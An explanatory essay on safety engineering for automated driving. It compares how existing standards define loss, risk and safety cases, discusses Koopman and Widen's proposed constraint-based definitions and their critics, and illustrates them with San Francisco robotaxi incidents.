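# Redefining loss, risk and safety cases for autonomous and AI-enabled transport

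## What loss, risk and safety case mean in existing standards

Transport safety engineering is the work of finding how a vehicle could hurt people or do other damage, making that unlikely, and convincing others that it is unlikely enough. Its basic terms come from published standards. Engineers identify the losses a vehicle could cause, estimate their risk, and argue in a document called a safety case that the remaining risk is acceptable. Regulators, customers and independent reviewers can check the argument.

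The terms loss, risk and safety case were developed for machines with a person at the controls. The driver or pilot handled situations the designers had not foreseen and kept the machine within its limits, and the onboard software did not change after approval. The hardware and software of an automated driving system (ADS) perform the whole driving task without a human supervisor, at least under set conditions. Part of that software is usually machine-learned, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that the core definitions no longer fit such vehicles. A single accident can illustrate most of these definitions.

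### From hazard to safety case

A car travels down a city street at 50 km/h after dark. A pedestrian steps off the kerb, and the car does not brake.

If a car travelling at 50 km/h on a dark street fails to brake for a pedestrian, the *hazard* is the failure to brake for a person in the way. ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. It is only potential because the same failure on an empty road hurts nobody. A hazard combined with a situation is a *hazardous event*, which here means the failure to brake together with the dark street, the speed and the pedestrian. The consultancy Kugler Maag gives the example of headlights going out on a winding country road at night. *Harm* is the injury that follows, and *severity* is an estimate of how bad that injury could be, on a scale from S0 to S3. Being hit at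 50 km/h may well kill the pedestrian, so this event belongs at S3.

*Risk* combines the severity of harm with its probability. As an invented example, suppose a car fails to brake for a crossing pedestrian once every 4 million km. One in ten of these failures ends in a collision (in the other nine, the pedestrian jumps back), and one in ten collisions is fatal. That makes one death per 400 million km. A car that lasts 250,000 km then has about a 0.06% chance of killing someone this way, and a fleet of 10,000 such cars would kill about six people.

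The hazard analysis in ISO 26262 uses classes instead of rates like these. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, for *exposure* (how often the situation arises) and for *controllability* (whether the people involved can avert the injury). Together the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D (the strictest), which sets how strict the development of the relevant parts must be. The level therefore depends partly on the driver's skill. For an event with the highest severity and exposure, the level is B if nearly every driver could avoid the crash and D if many could not.

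The controllability rating loses most of its meaning without a driver. A pedestrian can still jump clear, but nobody in the car can brake. Koopman and Widen call controllability "potentially problematic" for uncrewed vehicles, which seems to understate the problem. A cautious engineer could rate every hazard as uncontrollable, but stricter ratings don't address hazards that nobody has listed.

The *safety case* is an argument made up of claims and the evidence for them. For this car, the top claim might be that it brakes for pedestrians reliably enough on city streets, at up to 50 km/h, day and night. Narrower claims support it: the sensors detect people far enough away, the software recognises them as people, and the brakes still work if one circuit fails. Each needs evidence, such as track tests, simulations or records from the road. A reviewer works down from the top claim, looking for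 gaps. If all the night tests used dummies in light clothing, the evidence does not cover a person in a black coat, which also weakens the top claim.

### What the three automotive standards are for

Why the car failed to brake decides which standard applies.

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers hazards caused by malfunctions in safety-related electrical and electronic systems, such as an electrical fault in a brake controller. It applies to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. In the standard, "malfunction" means either a failure or behaviour that departs from what the designers intended. Koopman and Widen point out that this approach assumes that a car will be safe if it carries out its design intent perfectly.

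A vehicle can also be dangerous when nothing in it has broken. For example, its camera and software may work as designed but fail to recognise a pedestrian in a yellow coat because the training images contained too few people in yellow clothing. This is a *functional insufficiency*, a gap in the specification or a limit of performance that can cause danger, and it falls under ISO 21448, known as SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"). A specification has a gap if, for instance, nobody thought to write a requirement for pedestrians who push bicycles. Performance has a limit if a parked van hides the person from every sensor. Either weakness can have no effect until a *triggering condition*, such as the yellow coat, exposes it. Under SOTIF, engineers search for unknown dangerous scenarios and keep reducing that set until no unreasonable risk remains.

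UL 4600 addresses the whole autonomous product. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), it covers autonomous vehicles, now including trucks, and other products that operate without human supervision. For the accident on the dark street, it raises questions that a sound brake controller and a well-trained camera leave open: whether the car should have been on that street at night, what it does after it hits somebody, and how its maker finds out and protects the rest of the fleet. Much of UL 4600 consists of "prompt elements", topics for the writers of a safety case to work through. The scope clause of UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes these lists as non-exhaustive and the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, so a team can work through every prompt element and still have an incomplete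 safety case.

The three standards complement each other, so a maker can use them together. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026), an engineering paper, says that *ISO 26262* and *ISO 21448* are not enough on their own for vehicles that drive themselves, and proposes using UL 4600 and the newer ISO 5083 to cover what they leave out.

### The definitions side by side

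Two military standards belong in the comparison because they apply the same ideas to a far wider range of machines. The American one is MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). The British one is Defence Standard 00-56, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023). UL 4600's definition of a safety case comes from an earlier issue of the British standard. Koopman and Widen set out the chains of definitions for the automotive standards.

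| Standard | Harm or loss | Risk | Safety | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Harm: physical injury or damage to people's health | Probability of harm combined with its severity | Absence of unreasonable risk | Argument, with evidence from development work, that the vehicle's systems achieve functional safety |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | As in ISO 26262 | As in ISO 26262 | As in ISO 26262, plus SOTIF: no unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies | No separate definition |
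| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | Loss: a substantive adverse outcome for people, animals, property or the environment | Probability of a loss event combined with its severity | Acceptable remaining risk for the whole product, on the terms of its safety case | Structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment |
| MIL-STD-882E (2012) | Mishap: unintentional death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment | Severity of a mishap combined with its probability | Freedom from conditions that can cause any of these | Not a defined term; contracts can call for a "safety assessment report" |
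| Defence Standard 00-56 (Issue 8, 2023) | Harm: death, physical or psychological injury, or damage to health | Likelihood of harm combined with its severity | Freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm | As in UL 4600, and kept up through the system's life |

Existing standards use nearly the same formula for risk but differ in which kinds of harm they include. If a driverless delivery van rolled through a shop front at three in the morning, did $2 million of damage and hurt nobody, ISO 26262 would not count the damage. Engineers would rate the event only for the harm it could have done to anyone standing there. UL 4600 and MIL-STD-882E would both treat the damage as a loss. MIL-STD-882E classes damage from $1 million up to $10 million as "Critical", the same category as an accident that puts three people in hospital.

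Defence Standard 00-56 mentions property and the environment in its definition of a hazard, but it defines harm as harm to people, and risk in terms of harm. Its scope used to be wider. In the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), "safe" also covered material loss or damage, though not environmental damage. Counting property is therefore not new, and not every standard has moved towards it. Koopman and Widen want to go further and count harms such as blocking a fire engine.

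The standards differ on what "safe" means. Taken literally, the definition in MIL-STD-882E would make any moving vehicle unsafe, since all of them can cause injury. In practice, a designated official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in context according to society's moral concepts, which leaves much to the judgment of whoever interprets those concepts. Under UL 4600, the safety case must define what is acceptable and then show that the vehicle meets that definition. Anyone judging such a case should look for the definition before examining the evidence.

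Koopman and Widen report that car makers tend to assess hazards one at a time and deem a vehicle safe if no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. Together, forty hazards as rare as the one in the braking example would cause a death every 10 million km. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require calculating this combined risk, whereas UL 4600 highly recommends it.

Under the military standard MIL-STD-882E, the same car can receive a different risk level depending on whether it is assessed alone or as part of a fleet. The standard classes a death as "Catastrophic". If the chance of a death is 0.06% over one car's life, the standard's example scale rates it "Remote", which makes the risk "Serious". Across 10,000 such cars, the same chance means about six deaths. That fits the fleet wording for "Occasional", an event that will occur several times, and raises the risk to "High".

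Some of these standards are changing. The British standards body BSI lists ISO's *Road vehicles. Functional safety* (2018) as current but under review. The latest edition in UL 4600's document history is the third, from March 2023. The Pentagon reissued MIL-STD-882E in September 2023 with a change on civilian harm. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that it might be revised, cancelled or replaced by a non-government standard.

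### Four jobs that the definitions left to the driver

Koopman and Widen identify four things that safety engineers could leave to the human driver: handling surprises, staying within the vehicle's operating limits, fitting in with other road users and services, and obeying law and ethics.

Surprises are the most familiar. In San Francisco in 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her and stopped. It then lost track of her and pulled over, dragging her underneath. Most human drivers would have got out to look. SOTIF analysis is meant to find such scenarios in advance, but Koopman and Widen doubt that it can find enough of them if the dangers are "heavy-tailed", meaning very numerous and individually very rare. If there were a thousand kinds of surprise, and each occurred once in 100 million km on average, a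 car would meet one every 100,000 km on average. Yet a test programme of 10 million km would reveal only about 95 of the thousand kinds, leaving about 900 undiscovered at release.

The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds, weather and times of day, in which a system is designed to work. Safety cases are usually arguments for safety within those conditions, and people were responsible for staying within them, as when a pilot declines to fly into a storm. An ADS must itself refuse trips that would take it outside its ODD and cope with unexpected changes, such as an unforecast downpour. The usual response to such a change is to seek a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stopped state. Stopping well is hard, but noticing the need to stop is harder, because a machine-learned component may not detect that a scene differs from its training data in a way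 that matters.

A stopped car can be a problem. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. None was shown to have injured anyone, and many involved cars that were in the way but not moving dangerously. A driver who sees a large fire a few blocks ahead will often turn onto another street to avoid it, though no standard tells them to. Designers of an automated driving system (ADS) have to build that behavior into the vehicle, and they control neither the fire service nor the other traffic.

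Law and ethics can conflict with a calculation of risk. Tesla programmed a driver-assistance feature to roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 mph and later recalled it as a safety defect. Koopman and Widen imagine a study which finds that rolling stops prevent rear-end collisions. Total risk would then fall, but the car would still break the law by design. The ISO 26262 definition of "unreasonable risk" arguably covers this objection because it refers to society's morals, but it gives engineers little help in writing the requirement.

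Human drivers fail at all four jobs, as Koopman and Widen acknowledge. Remote staff can also take over some of the work for now, though a large fleet cannot rely on them for every difficulty. The problem for whoever writes the safety case is that it must now cover these duties, which were previously left to a licensed driver.

### Frozen, updated and self-changing software

The other assumption behind the old definitions was that the vehicle on the road was the same as the approved vehicle. Under ISO 26262, engineers in practice presume that a car is safe when it enters series production, and attribute any later safety defect to faulty development or manufacture. Whether this approach still works depends on how the software changes.

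Some machine-learned software is frozen after training. For example, developers train a network to recognise pedestrians, fix its parameters and install the same copy in every car. The network will keep responding to a given image as it did in the tests. Its safety is still harder to argue for than that of ordinary code, because no particular line makes the car brake for a pedestrian. The Ministry of Defence acknowledges in its standard that it may be impossible to trace a safety requirement through to machine-learned software, and the contractor must then offer some other argument.

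Makers can also update frozen software by retraining or rewriting it, testing the result and sending it to the fleet, often over the air, which is how Tesla removed the rolling stops. The software doesn't change between releases, but the safety case needs to be reviewed again at each one, because a network that has become better at spotting cyclists may have become worse at something else.

*Learning in operation* means that the vehicle changes its own behaviour while in service. After several false alarms at one crossing, for example, it might learn to brake later there. Two cars that were identical when they left the factory would come to behave differently, and nobody would have tested the current behaviour of either.

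In transport today, machine-learned driving software is generally frozen between releases and updated by its maker, in both robotaxis and driver-assistance systems. When fleets are said to "learn from every mile", the cars mostly send recordings to the maker, and the learning happens on the maker's computers before a tested release. Learning in operation does not appear to be an established way of running the driving functions of vehicles in commercial service, though makers publish few details and there may be exceptions. Cars have long made small adjustments to themselves, such as when an engine controller relearns the end stop of its throttle valve. That changes one value within limits that engineers set beforehand, which is much more limited than a car changing how it recognises pedestrians.

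## Whether to change the definitions or stretch the old ones

A team writing a safety case for a driverless car has to choose its vocabulary before it writes the first claim. It could keep the terms of ISO 26262 and read them broadly, keep "safety" narrow and deal with fairness in a separate document, or replace the core terms, as Koopman and Widen prefer.

### The six proposed definitions

The six definitions build on one another. Risk depends on losses, constraints limit risk, and a vehicle is acceptable if a safety case shows that it meets every constraint. Stakeholders include anyone a loss might affect, so pedestrians and fire crews count along with customers and regulators.

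| Term | Existing wording | Proposed meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | ISO 26262 has "harm", meaning injury to people. UL 4600 has "loss", which adds animals, property and the environment | Any adverse outcome, including damage to the vehicle itself and "negative societal externalities", such as a blocked fire engine |
| Risk | Probability of harm or loss combined with its severity | Probability of a loss, or of a pattern of losses, combined with how much the consequences matter to stakeholders |
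| Safety constraint | Not a core term in the three automotive standards | A limit that stakeholders set, either on risk or on "other aspects of the system" |
| Safety engineering | Not a core term in the three automotive standards | Methodical work to make a system meet all its safety constraints throughout its life, including feedback from the field |
| Safety case | UL 4600: structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment | Structured argument, with evidence, that safety engineering has made the system meet "a comprehensive set of safety constraints" |
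| Acceptable | UL 4600: sufficient to achieve the overall risk that the safety case sets | "meets all safety constraints as shown by a safety case" |

Koopman and Widen tried to stay close to existing definitions, so much of this is familiar. Their main change to the definition of risk is to replace severity with importance to stakeholders. Ten low-speed collisions would each rate low for severity, but if all ten involved wheelchair users, stakeholders might care about the pattern far more than the minor injuries alone would warrant. Koopman and Widen also stop limiting the safety case to a "given environment", because an automated driving system (ADS) must also cope outside that environment. They prefer "acceptable safety" to "safe" on its own, because the constraints have to specify to whom the safety is acceptable.

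A draft that Koopman circulated after an April 2024 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany defined a safety constraint as a limit on risk only. The published version also allows limits on "other aspects of the system", so a rule to stop fully at stop signs can be a safety constraint even if breaking it would lower the risk.

### From lowering risk to meeting constraints

Positive risk balance requires automated vehicles to cause less harm overall than the human driving they replace, so only total harm counts. Koopman and Widen imagine vehicles that halve road deaths but double the deaths of pedestrians. As an invented example, suppose human drivers in a region kill 100 people a year, 20 of them pedestrians. Design A would kill 50 people, 40 of them pedestrians. Design B would kill 60, 18 of them pedestrians. Both designs reduce total deaths, and A reduces them more. But under a constraint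 that no group may face more risk than before, only B could be deployed.

B also kills ten more people a year than A. Koopman and Widen accept that constraints can reduce a system's net benefits, and possibly its net safety, and anyone who adopts their definitions has to accept this too.

In a companion paper, Koopman and Widen list six criteria for an acceptably safe vehicle. It should achieve a positive risk balance, avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people, not drive negligently, conform to industry standards, meet regulators' requirements on specific risks, and address ethical and equity concerns. The new definitions turn such criteria into constraints that must all hold at once. Koopman told the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International in 2025 that once a maker meets them all, it can optimise whatever it likes, whether safety or profit. He pointed to Cruise, which had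 to shut down operations after the dragging accident even though it claimed a dramatic advantage over human drivers.

The contrast with "risk optimisation" is somewhat exaggerated. Car makers who follow ISO 26262 already check each hazard against a limit, which is a form of constraint satisfaction. The proposal adds constraints on totals and patterns of harm, and on conduct that may not harm anyone.

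Constraints can also spare engineers an analysis they could never finish. To rate the hazard of a robotaxi stopping in front of a fire engine, a designer would need to know how often such a delay causes a death. Koopman and Widen would instead require the car to leave the travel lane when a fire engine with its lights and siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk the software estimates. Another of their rules would keep robotaxis off a road where one has already got stuck.

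Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, put constraints at the centre of safety two decades earlier with her 2004 accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, a system has constraints on its behaviour, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and controllers that enforce them. The controllers can be software, pilots, managers or regulators. Each gives commands, receives feedback and relies on a model of whatever it controls. Accidents happen when this control is inadequate, often because a controller's model no longer matches reality, and they can happen even when every component works as designed.

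The Cruise accident fits this model well. One constraint would be that a car must not move while a person is underneath it. The software's model of the scene no longer included the pedestrian, so the software commanded a manoeuvre that would have been sensible on an empty road. Analysts who use STPA, the hazard analysis method built on STAMP, start with the losses that stakeholders want to prevent and derive hazards and constraints from those losses. They then draw the control structure and examine how each command could be unsafe, for example because it comes too late or not at all.

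Leveson lets stakeholders count anything they value as a loss, including a failed mission, so a broad definition of loss is not new. Koopman and Widen do not cite her, and their constraints differ from hers. Leveson derives constraints from a hazard analysis, whereas Koopman and Widen let stakeholders impose them directly. Their constraints can also be numerical limits on risk, which Leveson's model, STAMP, largely does not use. STAMP requires engineers to work out who enforces each constraint and with what information, which Koopman and Widen's six definitions leave to the safety case.

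### Why reinterpretation might fail

Koopman and Widen considered a broader reading of the old terms but rejected it. They think that firms that care mainly about compliance have a strong incentive to choose the cheapest reading, and that a standard's meaning should be clear from its own text, without separate, non-binding guidance.

Rolling stops illustrate the problem. A conscientious engineer can argue that programming a car to break the law offends society's morals and so creates an unreasonable risk. A colleague with a deadline can reply, with at least as much support from the text of ISO 26262, that risk in the standard means injury to people, and that the car passes because there are no extra injuries in the data.

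In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) described absence of unreasonable risk as "not dangerous enough to be recalled". He compared it to requiring only that food be free of poison, which is a lower standard than requiring it to be edible.

There is little evidence on how firms read the definitions. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues report in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* that participants in the Dagstuhl seminar discussed people who treat standards as checklists, and conflicts in standards committees between engineers and corporate interests. Koopman co-organised the seminar and Widen attended it, so this is not independent support. Nobody seems to have measured how often a narrow reading of the definitions has let a dangerous vehicle through.

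### The case for keeping the old terms

No car maker or standards body appears to have published a direct reply to the six definitions. Most of the arguments against them come from related disputes and from how standards work in practice.

Engineers at a car's many suppliers rely on common terms, but neighbouring fields can use one word in different senses. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines risk by probability and severity. Peter Ladkin, a system safety specialist at Bielefeld University, pointed out in *Confusion over Risk, Yet Again* (2017) that if the IEC's guide to cybersecurity keeps that definition, "cybersecurity risk" will mean something completely different from what most people in cybersecurity mean by it. The same confusion could arise inside one car company if the brake engineers and the driving-software engineers defined risk differently.

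Koopman argued for new definitions at a 2024 seminar held by SAFER, a Swedish vehicle-safety centre. Oana Robescu of Volvo Autonomous Solutions also spoke there and called for greater harmonisation, according to SAFER's *Safety seminar with Prof. Koopman successfully concluded* (2024), though she was not responding to his definitions.

New definitions could also cast doubt on existing certificates and contracts. For example, a supplier might sell a brake controller certified to ISO 26262, under a contract that uses the standard's definition of unreasonable risk. If a new edition required the product to meet all stakeholder constraints, the supplier could not tell whether its controller conformed, because constraints from a city or fire department apply to the whole vehicle. Assessors might have to reopen certificates for parts that had not changed, and lawyers would argue over which edition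 applied to each contract.

Redefining "acceptable" also raises a legal difficulty. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, can act against a defect that poses "an unreasonable risk to safety", so the phrase in ISO 26262 resembles the test a maker will face in a recall. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) describes a similar test in the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to ensure that the risk remaining after treatment is acceptable for each hazard and overall. However, the act leaves most requirements for road vehicles to separate legislation. If engineers use "acceptable" to mean "meets every stakeholder constraint", a court may read their documents differently. A plaintiff could also present one missed constraint as the maker's admission that its car was not acceptably safe. Koopman and Widen leave legal terminology to another paper.

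The hardest objection to answer seems to be that a team cannot tell when its list of constraints is complete. The safety case needs a "comprehensive" set, and the vehicle must meet all of it. But Koopman and Widen mention requirements that do not exist yet, such as future case law, and their examples of safety problems include robotaxis that draw passengers away from public transport. A slide by Koopman (2024) lists children, disabled pedestrians and cyclists as groups that might face greater risk, and ends with "Etc." If a maker checks 20 groups, and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will appear worse off when none is.

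Stakeholders can also make incompatible demands. A fire department may want a car that cannot interpret its surroundings to leave the lane at once, while a pedestrian group wants it to stay put until there is certainly nobody underneath. Without a rule for whose demands count, either no car can be acceptable or the maker chooses which demands to meet. The maker could make that choice in its own interest, just as it could when interpreting ISO 26262.

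### Replies to the objections

To address concerns about shared vocabulary and certificates, Koopman and Widen suggest putting the new terms in UL 4600. ISO 26262 could keep its narrower terms, as long as teams using the broader ones can still conform to it. The brake supplier's certificate would then remain valid, and its evidence would support one branch of a larger argument. Absence of unreasonable risk and positive risk balance would both remain possible constraints.

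The existing vocabulary is also less uniform than the objection implies. Standards already differ on whether a wrecked shop front counts as harm. In 1998 Ladkin used a simple example to show that standard definitions of hazard and risk were deficient, and he cited Leveson's observation that people in system safety had not always used terms consistently. Standards bodies also revise their definitions. In *Notions of Risk*, Ladkin welcomed the fact that ISO/IEC Guide 73, a risk management vocabulary, had replaced the project manager's idea of risk as the chance that things will go badly wrong.

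American recall practice is arguably closer to the new definition of risk than to the old one. NHTSA looks for patterns of losses and has not historically weighed them against a vehicle's net benefit. *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (Koopman, 2025) cites NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system, which involved 956 crashes and 29 deaths. The recall that followed did not rest on a single reproducible defect. This practice weakens the legal objection in the US, but it does not settle how a court should interpret "acceptable".

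The problem of an endless list of constraints has only a partial answer. Human drivers also have duties that nobody has written down in full, and courts work out what negligence means case by case. A safety case can at least state which constraints it covers, who asked for each one and how the maker will add more. Reviewers can then dispute the list, but they still need a rule for deciding whose demands belong on it, and the six definitions do not provide one.

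### Reading the old terms more widely

Some engineers already express several constraints in the old vocabulary. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a proposed structure for safety arguments, keeps "unreasonable risk" but has teams define it through acceptance criteria that depend on stakeholders. Some criteria are global and others are specific to particular scenarios, and the maker must keep checking both after release. *Risk Management Core* (2023) also allows several criteria at once, such as deaths per year and positive risk balance. Waymo, too, aims for the absence of unreasonable risk and maps hazards to an explicit set of acceptance criteria, according to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025).

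This approach can do more than Koopman and Widen's brief dismissal suggests. A criterion that capped pedestrian deaths at 20 a year would rule out design A without any change to the definitions. *Acceptable Misalignment* makes the justification of residual risk depend partly on who bears it and who has the power to accept it, which brings in fairness without a new definition of risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies established safety methods beyond transport, to the most advanced AI models, and treats a model's deceptive behaviour as a hazardous event.

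Under ISO 26262, however, a team can't stretch the definition of risk beyond injury. A rolling stop that endangers nobody is not a risk, however many criteria the team adds, and a robotaxi that blocks a fire station counts as one only because of the injuries the delay might cause. A willing team can use the old terms to get most of what Koopman and Widen want, but a reluctant team can still leave out any criterion it expects to fail.

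### Putting ethics in a second case

*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) proposes a template for an ethics assurance case, which uses the method of a safety case to argue that a system is ethically acceptable. The top claim of the template, called PRAISE and developed at the University of York, is that people affected by the system could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. Arguments about benefits, unjustified harm, human autonomy and justice support this claim, and transparency supports all of these arguments.

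Their example is an imaginary robotaxi service that runs from a city's main railway station to places within a five-mile-wide area. The team lists the benefits to each group, the remaining risks and the constraints on people's autonomy, then compares how these are distributed. If pedestrians bear risk and gain nothing, the service cannot go ahead as designed. If they gain only a little, they must receive more benefits or other compensation. The team also checks whether the service would entrench existing inequalities, for example by being hard for disabled people to use.

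Finally, specialists and the affected groups, or representatives they trust, adjust the plan until nobody has to make an unpalatable compromise. Taxi drivers might get retraining, and the council might promise to publish air-quality data and to reconsider the service if air quality falls below an agreed standard. Design A would probably fail early, because it is hard to see what would compensate pedestrians for 20 more deaths a year.

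With a second case for ethics, engineers can keep a narrow definition of safety and their existing ISO certificates. PRAISE also has a procedure for weighing stakeholders' objections, which the six definitions lack. But Porter and colleagues regard safety as part of ethics, so their safety argument belongs to the ethics case, under unjustified harm. They extend harm to psychological damage and invasions of privacy, and leave open how to measure these and how much is tolerable. The list of harms is therefore still open-ended, but it is now in the ethics case.

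*E-LENS* (2025) uses STPA to build ethics assurance cases from users' ethical requirements. This is an odd starting point for a road vehicle, because the pedestrians it encounters are not its users.

The bigger weakness is enforcement. If a regulator can block a release over a poor safety case but not a poor ethics case, makers will put their effort into the safety case. Troubitsyna and colleagues report that the Dagstuhl participants also doubted that keeping ethics and security in separate silos would work for autonomous systems. Some of the gaps Koopman and Widen describe are plain engineering problems. A car that fails to notice it has left its operational design domain (ODD) needs a better safety case, whatever its ethics case contains.

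### Whether learning or the missing driver forces the change

Most of Koopman and Widen's argument depends on the absence of a human driver, although their paper opens with machine learning. A driverless car whose programmers wrote every rule by hand could still block a fire engine, roll through a stop sign or leave its ODD, so it would need nearly all of the proposed constraints. If a car instead had machine-learned pedestrian detection and an attentive human driver, its maker would have to show that the detection works and recheck it after each update, but the driver would still deal with fire engines and stop signs.

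The broad definition of loss does not depend on removing the driver or on software that changes, since a wrecked shop front costs the same whoever was driving. The new safety case and the constraints on conduct come mainly from removing the driver. Changing software matters most for safety engineering, which now has to continue throughout the vehicle's life. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warned that any software update or change in the environment may invalidate previous experience. This applies to hand-written updates too, and none of the six definitions mentions learning in operation.

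Troubitsyna and colleagues also argue that safety is a property of the whole system, so in some respects learned components should not radically change how engineers approach it. But they call for new methods, for instance to trace requirements through to training data.

The old definitions can still work when a system has no driver. Driverless metros such as the one in Lille, which opened in 1983, have run under them for decades. These metros use closed tracks, where designers can foresee most of what might happen. The definitions are harder to apply when a driverless vehicle uses open streets, and learned perception adds to the difficulty because it can fail on things its makers never thought to test.

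### Reception since 2024

Koopman gave the same six definitions in talks in February and June 2025. In *Just Turn Off All the Computers*, a November 2025 episode of the podcast Embedded, he described risk analysis in conventional terms, as identifying what can go wrong, deciding how likely it is and how big a loss it would create, and combining the two. This is compatible with his proposal, which keeps hazard analysis as one part of safety engineering, but it also suggests that the old vocabulary is still easier to explain.

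Koopman still had the same aim in June 2026, when the programme of the Autonomous Vehicle Technology Expo listed his talk on the need to move from risk optimisation to satisfying multiple constraints. James (2026) reported in *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety* that Koopman now applies his concerns to humanoid robots and anything else with AI that can affect the outside world.

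Koopman placed a draft of the definitions in the public domain so that standards committees could use it, but no published standard appears to have adopted them. Even UL 4600, the standard he originated, is still in its third edition, which predates the proposal.

A team can act without waiting for a new edition of the standards, because UL 4600 already lets it define what is acceptable in its safety case. It can make each constraint a top-level claim and keep ISO 26262's terms for parts such as the brake controller. The team would need to state at the start which meaning of "risk" applies where, or a reviewer may mistake a claim about injuries for a claim about every kind of loss.

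## Deciding what counts as a loss

A team that sets its own definition of acceptable risk starts by listing losses. An outcome left off the list tends to stay off, because engineers look for the causes of the losses they have written down.

### Drawing up the list

It helps to start with the people who could lose something rather than with the vehicle. For a city robotaxi, they include its passengers, everyone else on the street, owners of nearby property, bus passengers, and fire and ambulance crews. They also include people the car never comes near, such as a man having a heart attack eight blocks away while his ambulance waits behind it. The team asks each group, or someone who can speak for it, which outcomes it considers losses, and records who named each one.

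An entry in the list of losses should describe an outcome, not a cause. "The car stops in a travel lane" belongs among the hazards, since most such stops hurt nobody. "A fire crew arrives late" is an outcome. A stalled car, a car that drives over a hose, or a remote worker who doesn't answer the phone could each cause it.

A first draft, leaving aside animals, the environment and the car itself, might look like this:

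1. The vehicle kills or injures someone.
2. Someone's injury or illness gets worse because help arrives late.
3. The vehicle damages property, or a fire spreads because the crew arrives late.
4. An emergency crew loses time to the vehicle, whether or not anyone suffers for it.
5. Many people cannot leave a place because vehicles block the way.

A list limited to injuries would include only the first two entries, and a team that thinks mainly about crashes may miss the second. UL 4600 adds the third. Koopman and Widen would add the last two as "negative societal externalities", meaning harms to people who have no part in the trip.

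The team can then test the draft against past incidents. If an incident matches no entry, they add one or write down why they left it out.

### A stop that blocks a fire engine

Suppose a robotaxi's software cannot interpret the scene ahead, and the car can either stop in the travel lane or creep to the kerb. Suppose also that stopping in the lane leads to a collision injury one time in a million, and creeping to the kerb leads to one three times in a million, because a cyclist may be alongside. A team that counts only crash injuries as losses will program the car to stop in the lane.

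Now suppose that one stop in 2,000 holds up a fire engine or ambulance, that one hold-up in 100 causes or worsens an injury, and that a car at the kerb holds up nobody. Stopping in the lane then causes six injuries per million stops, and the kerb is the better choice. But if only one hold-up in 1,000 causes or worsens an injury, the total is 1.5 per million and stopping in the lane is again the better choice. The answer changes at one in 250, and a robotaxi maker is unlikely to know whether the real rate is higher or lower than that.

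The fourth entry on the list avoids this problem, because anyone can count how often a car holds up a fire engine without knowing what happened at the fire.

### The record in San Francisco

By 8 August 2023, the San Francisco Fire Department had written 55 reports of driverless cars interfering with its work, according to the news site Mission Local (2023). Koopman and Widen give a later total of 74. That month, city officials also presented state regulators with a broader count of almost 600 incidents reported since driverless operations began. Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023), in *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, called that figure "likely a fraction" of the real number, because Cruise and Waymo did not disclose how often their cars stopped unexpectedly.

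Many of the fire department's reports describe stopped cars. On 7 June 2023, a driverless car blocked Engine 2 in its station, and putting the car into manual mode and moving it took more than eight minutes. On 14 July, a Cruise car blocked both places where a crew could have set up its ladder at a burning, fully occupied apartment building. The crew waited 30 seconds, but the car did not move. City officials told regulators that a fire can double in size in one minute.

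Other cars caused trouble by continuing to drive. In January 2023, a firefighter smashed the window of a Cruise car to stop it advancing on crews and hoses. On 9 May, another Cruise car ran over hoses outside a fire station and did several thousand dollars of damage.

These accounts come from one side, and the fire chief was arguing against the robotaxis' expansion at the time. They also don't include a count of the human drivers who got in the way over the same months. They show that interference happened repeatedly, but not that robotaxis cause more of it per kilometre than other cars.

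The mass strandings are better documented. Koopman and Widen describe one from 2023 that was blamed on a concert, which had overloaded the mobile phone network in a neighbouring area. They ask what a power cut or an earthquake would do. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco.

According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and staff had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The 1,500 figure probably counts stops, not cars, since Waymo had only about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026), which covers a hearing the following March, reports that city officials used Waymo's data to count nearly 1,600 stoppages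 of at least two minutes. At the hearing, a city supervisor showed video of fire trucks and buses stuck behind the robotaxis.

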